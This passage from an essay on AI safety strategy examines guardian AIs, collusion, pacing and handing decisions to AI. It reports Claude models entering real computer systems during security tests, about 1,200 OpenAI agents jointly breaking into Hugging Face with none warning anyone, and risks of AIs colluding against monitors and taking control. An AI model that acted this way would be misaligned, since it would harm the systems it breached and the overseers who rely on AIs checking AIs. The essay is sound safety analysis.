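The guardian reduces the risk from 20% to about 7% if u is 5%, but raises it to more than 26% if u is 25%. It is worth building only if u is below about 18%. The chance that ordinary AIs are unsafe and the chance that the guardian is unsafe are also likely to rise together, because companies that often fail to make ordinary AIs safe will probably fail with the guardian as well.

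The main reason to trust the best current AI systems seems to be that they are not yet able to do enough damage. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026. The reviewers, who work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, gave as their best guess that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training methods.

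That reason cannot apply to a guardian, which has to be capable enough to beat a dangerous AI. The better a system is at the job, the less its limitations protect people from it. Jurkovic and colleagues did only a light review, based solely on Anthropic's own report, but they found that report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend).

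Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation. To look for other cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. At five minutes each, one person would have needed more than 380 working years to review them, which helps explain why companies use AI to check AI. Claude found the four known cases again and no others as serious. That is some evidence that the review worked, though it relied on Claude to assess the behaviour of Claude models.

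### Collusion

Several guardians could watch each other, provided they did not collude at people's expense. This is a familiar objection to Drexler's approach, according to *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*. Drexler and Christiano both think people can prevent collusion.

Large conspiracies are fragile if their members decide independently. If each of 100 AIs has a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 AIs, that chance falls to about one in 23,000.

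Copies of one model may not decide independently, though. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, many of them working together. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website about the case, reports that METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn people. If each agent had had an independent 1% chance of trying, the chance that none would try would have been about six in a million. Either the individual chance was far lower than 1% or the agents tended to make the same choice. Nobody had offered them a reward for speaking up, so the incident did not test Brin's scheme.

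Rewards can break up conspiracies among people. Since 1993 the US Justice Department has let the first company that confesses to a price-fixing cartel escape criminal prosecution, and confessions went from about one a year to more than one a month. The members of a cartel are already rivals, and each knows that another may confess first. The Justice Department can also check whether a confession is true, and companies expect it to keep its promise. Brin, however, does not say how a court for AIs would work. If people could not follow what the AIs were doing, they might not be able to tell true accusations from false ones. In imperial Rome, informers received a quarter of the property of anyone they got convicted of treason, and many of the rich people they accused were innocent.

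Brin's rewards could also undermine the equality his scheme depends on. An AI that caught a little more wrongdoing than its rivals would receive more processing power, which would help it catch more. If it gained 10% on the others each year, it would be almost seven times as strong as each of them after 20 years. Governments would then have to break it up, as they sometimes break up companies, or reward it with something that did not make it stronger.

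### When attack is easier than defence

A trustworthy guardian that is more intelligent than its opponent can still lose if attacking is easier than defending. Computer security gives some evidence of this. AI can find software flaws quickly, but someone then has to write and test a fix, and millions of users may have to install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm hit more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals. The worm used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix.

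Defenders have some advantages too. Attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws, and a fix is permanent, so attackers have to keep finding new flaws. If AI learns to fix flaws as quickly as it finds them, defenders could end up better off than they were before AI.

Defenders usually have to protect more targets than attackers have to attack. Suppose good actors have 99% of all computing power and divide it equally among 1,000 hospitals, while a criminal uses the other 1% against a single hospital. The criminal then has about ten times as much computing power as that hospital. The hospitals can reverse this advantage by working together, since a flaw that one hospital finds and fixes is then fixed for all those that use the same software.

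Some defences need time more than intelligence. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in two days, but then needed most of the year to test it and start mass production. An AI that designed the vaccine in two seconds would have saved only two days.

Defenders must also be allowed to use the best AI. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the company could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models in its defence and had to use Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. The US government had made the American companies limit their models' security skills before releasing them. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, also describes a Chinese open model helping to defend an American company. This supports LeCun's position, since a restriction aimed at attackers made it harder for the company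 they attacked to defend itself.

### Bystanders to a balance of power

Even if rival AIs keep each other in check, people may not benefit. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each feared that one of the others would grow too strong. They preserved the balance by each taking a piece of Poland, and after two more partitions, in 1793 and 1795, Poland no longer existed as a state. The three powers didn't have to trust each other very much, only to agree that dividing a weak neighbour was better than fighting each other.

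Poland might have survived if it had been able to make the balance of power depend on it. People are in a better position than Poland as long as they own the computers and supply the electricity, because an AI that attacked them would lose more than it gained. But then they are relying on their control over the AIs rather than on one AI outwitting another.

If they have no such hold, they will depend on the guardian's goodwill, as the mountain gorillas do. Rangers have served the gorillas very well, but the gorillas have no say in where the park ends or how many tourists visit. LeCun's phrase also leaves open whose AI is the good one. An AI that protected its owner from every rival would be good for the owner but might be dangerous to everyone else.

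### AI that cares for people as a mother does

It would be better to have AI that people don't need protection from. *Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, points out that a more intelligent being can outplay a less intelligent one only if it wants to or does not care, so developers could try to shape what it wants. The best-known version of this idea is Hinton's proposal for AI that cares for people as a mother cares for her baby. Hinton explains that you can fire an assistant, but "you can't fire your mother" (quoted in Boran, 2026, *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*).

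This proposal is consistent with every premise of the gorilla argument. Hinton accepts that AI will decide what happens to people and wants it to decide kindly. He expects the kindness to last because most caring AIs would not want people to die, and so would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct. The reasoning is sound for a single AI. A mother who loves her son would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to him, even if it also made her happier. But AI companies replace their models every few months. If each new generation had a 99% chance of inheriting the care, the chance that it survived 100 generations would be only about 37%. Competition could reduce the care faster if looking after people left an AI with fewer resources for growth than its rivals had.

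Critics have focused on the word "maternal". The philosopher Paul Thagard, whom Boran cites, argues that a mother's care depends on hormones and other bodily mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could only simulate it. People who were well looked after might not mind. Boran raises a more serious worry, that a simulation may not last when the incentives change, although human parents sometimes change their behaviour too. Harrison Dupré doubts that a maternal instinct exists, since many mothers do not feel attached to a new baby at once and often have to learn the bond. If so, that is mildly encouraging for Hinton, because developers are more likely to succeed in training a bond that can be learned than in copying one that evolution built into the body.

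Another weakness of Hinton's scheme is that natural selection made maternal care conditional. A giant panda that has twins in the wild, for example, usually raises one and abandons the other. An AI that cared about people in general might make similar choices among eight billion of them. And unlike children, who grow up and take over their own affairs, people in the scheme would stay infants for ever. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton because she wants AI to preserve human dignity and agency.

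Developers would also have to get this right before the AI became too powerful to correct, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence suggest that nobody can yet confirm what a model cares about.

### Making people more intelligent

Raising human intelligence would challenge premise 3, that AI will be more intelligent than humans, but the known methods are far too slow. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing among embryos by genetic score would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points on average. If every family did this in every generation, average IQ would rise by about eight points in a century, roughly half the gap between an average person and one at the 84th percentile. Better genetic data would increase the gain, but the children would still need about 20 years to grow up.

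School also raises IQ. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob found in 2018 that each extra year of education adds one to five points, but nobody can stay in school long enough to keep up with a system that improves every few months. Brain implants have let paralysed people move a cursor and type by thinking, but there is no good evidence that an implant makes a healthy person think better.

People can also become more capable by using AI, which Brin's essay calls "amplification intelligence". This is already happening, but the history of chess suggests that it works only while the human still adds something. Cleverer people would also build cleverer AI, so enhancement would narrow the gap only if they put more of their extra ability into controlling AI than into improving it.

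### Pacing

The gap would also stay smaller if AI improved more slowly. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. To slow the use of AI to build better AI, they would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. The fifth part was a way to control the pace of the most advanced development. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

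A fixed wait has little effect while each new model takes a year to build, but it matters more as AI speeds up the work. If every generation needs help from the one before, a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six generations a year, however fast the AIs become. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26. The wait is less effective at limiting progress than at limiting the number of generations, because companies could compensate by making each generation a larger improvement.

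It is reasonable to worry about speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but much too small. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that estimated Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The United States is not that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would need an international agreement. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible,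 negotiate, and resume only if China seemed determined to race.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the safety problem is. A few months' delay is valuable if the problem needs another year or two of careful work, but hardly matters if it needs decades.

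Amodei is also a competitor in the race he wants to slow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning and asks whether the industry should be policing itself. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. When the critic Nathan Calvin pointed to the company's $500 billion in deals for computing power, Amodei answered that the deals were ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei argued that a company can do much more to move others towards safer habits if it is at the frontier. That may be true, but every company in a race can make the same argument, which is a good reason to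 want a law that binds them all.

Pacing postpones premise 3 but doesn't refute it, so the value of pacing depends on what people do with the extra time. They could learn how to control more capable AI, which would weaken premise 4, or decide not to build superintelligence at all, as Aguirre recommends.

### Handing over decisions on purpose

People might also choose to let a superintelligent AI make important decisions because they expect it to decide better than they would. AI would then decide the fate of humans, as in the gorilla argument's conclusion, but it would not need to outwit anybody. Humans would have chosen to hand over control, a choice gorillas never had.

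There is a good case for handing some decisions to AI. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and if AI drivers had half as many fatal crashes, insisting on human drivers would mean about 600,000 more deaths a year. The case is weaker for decisions about what a society should aim at. A system that is better than people at reaching goals can work out how to cut taxes or hospital waiting lists, but that skill doesn't determine how much people should care about each.

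Letting an AI drive a car is different from letting it govern, but the difference blurs as the tasks add up. A government in which AI drafts the budget, assesses benefit claims and advises judges has handed over a good deal of governing without voting to do so. The main question is then whether people could take those decisions back. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France airliner switched itself off over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died.

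Aguirre accepts that people may one day choose to build AIs that act as wise and powerful benefactors, but only once they understand how to do it safely and only if humanity as a whole makes the choice. Waiting means losing whatever the AI would have done better in the meantime. For driving, that loss could be very large, and a government that regretted handing it over to AI could bring back human drivers. But if it gave an AI command of its army, it might not be able to reverse the decision.
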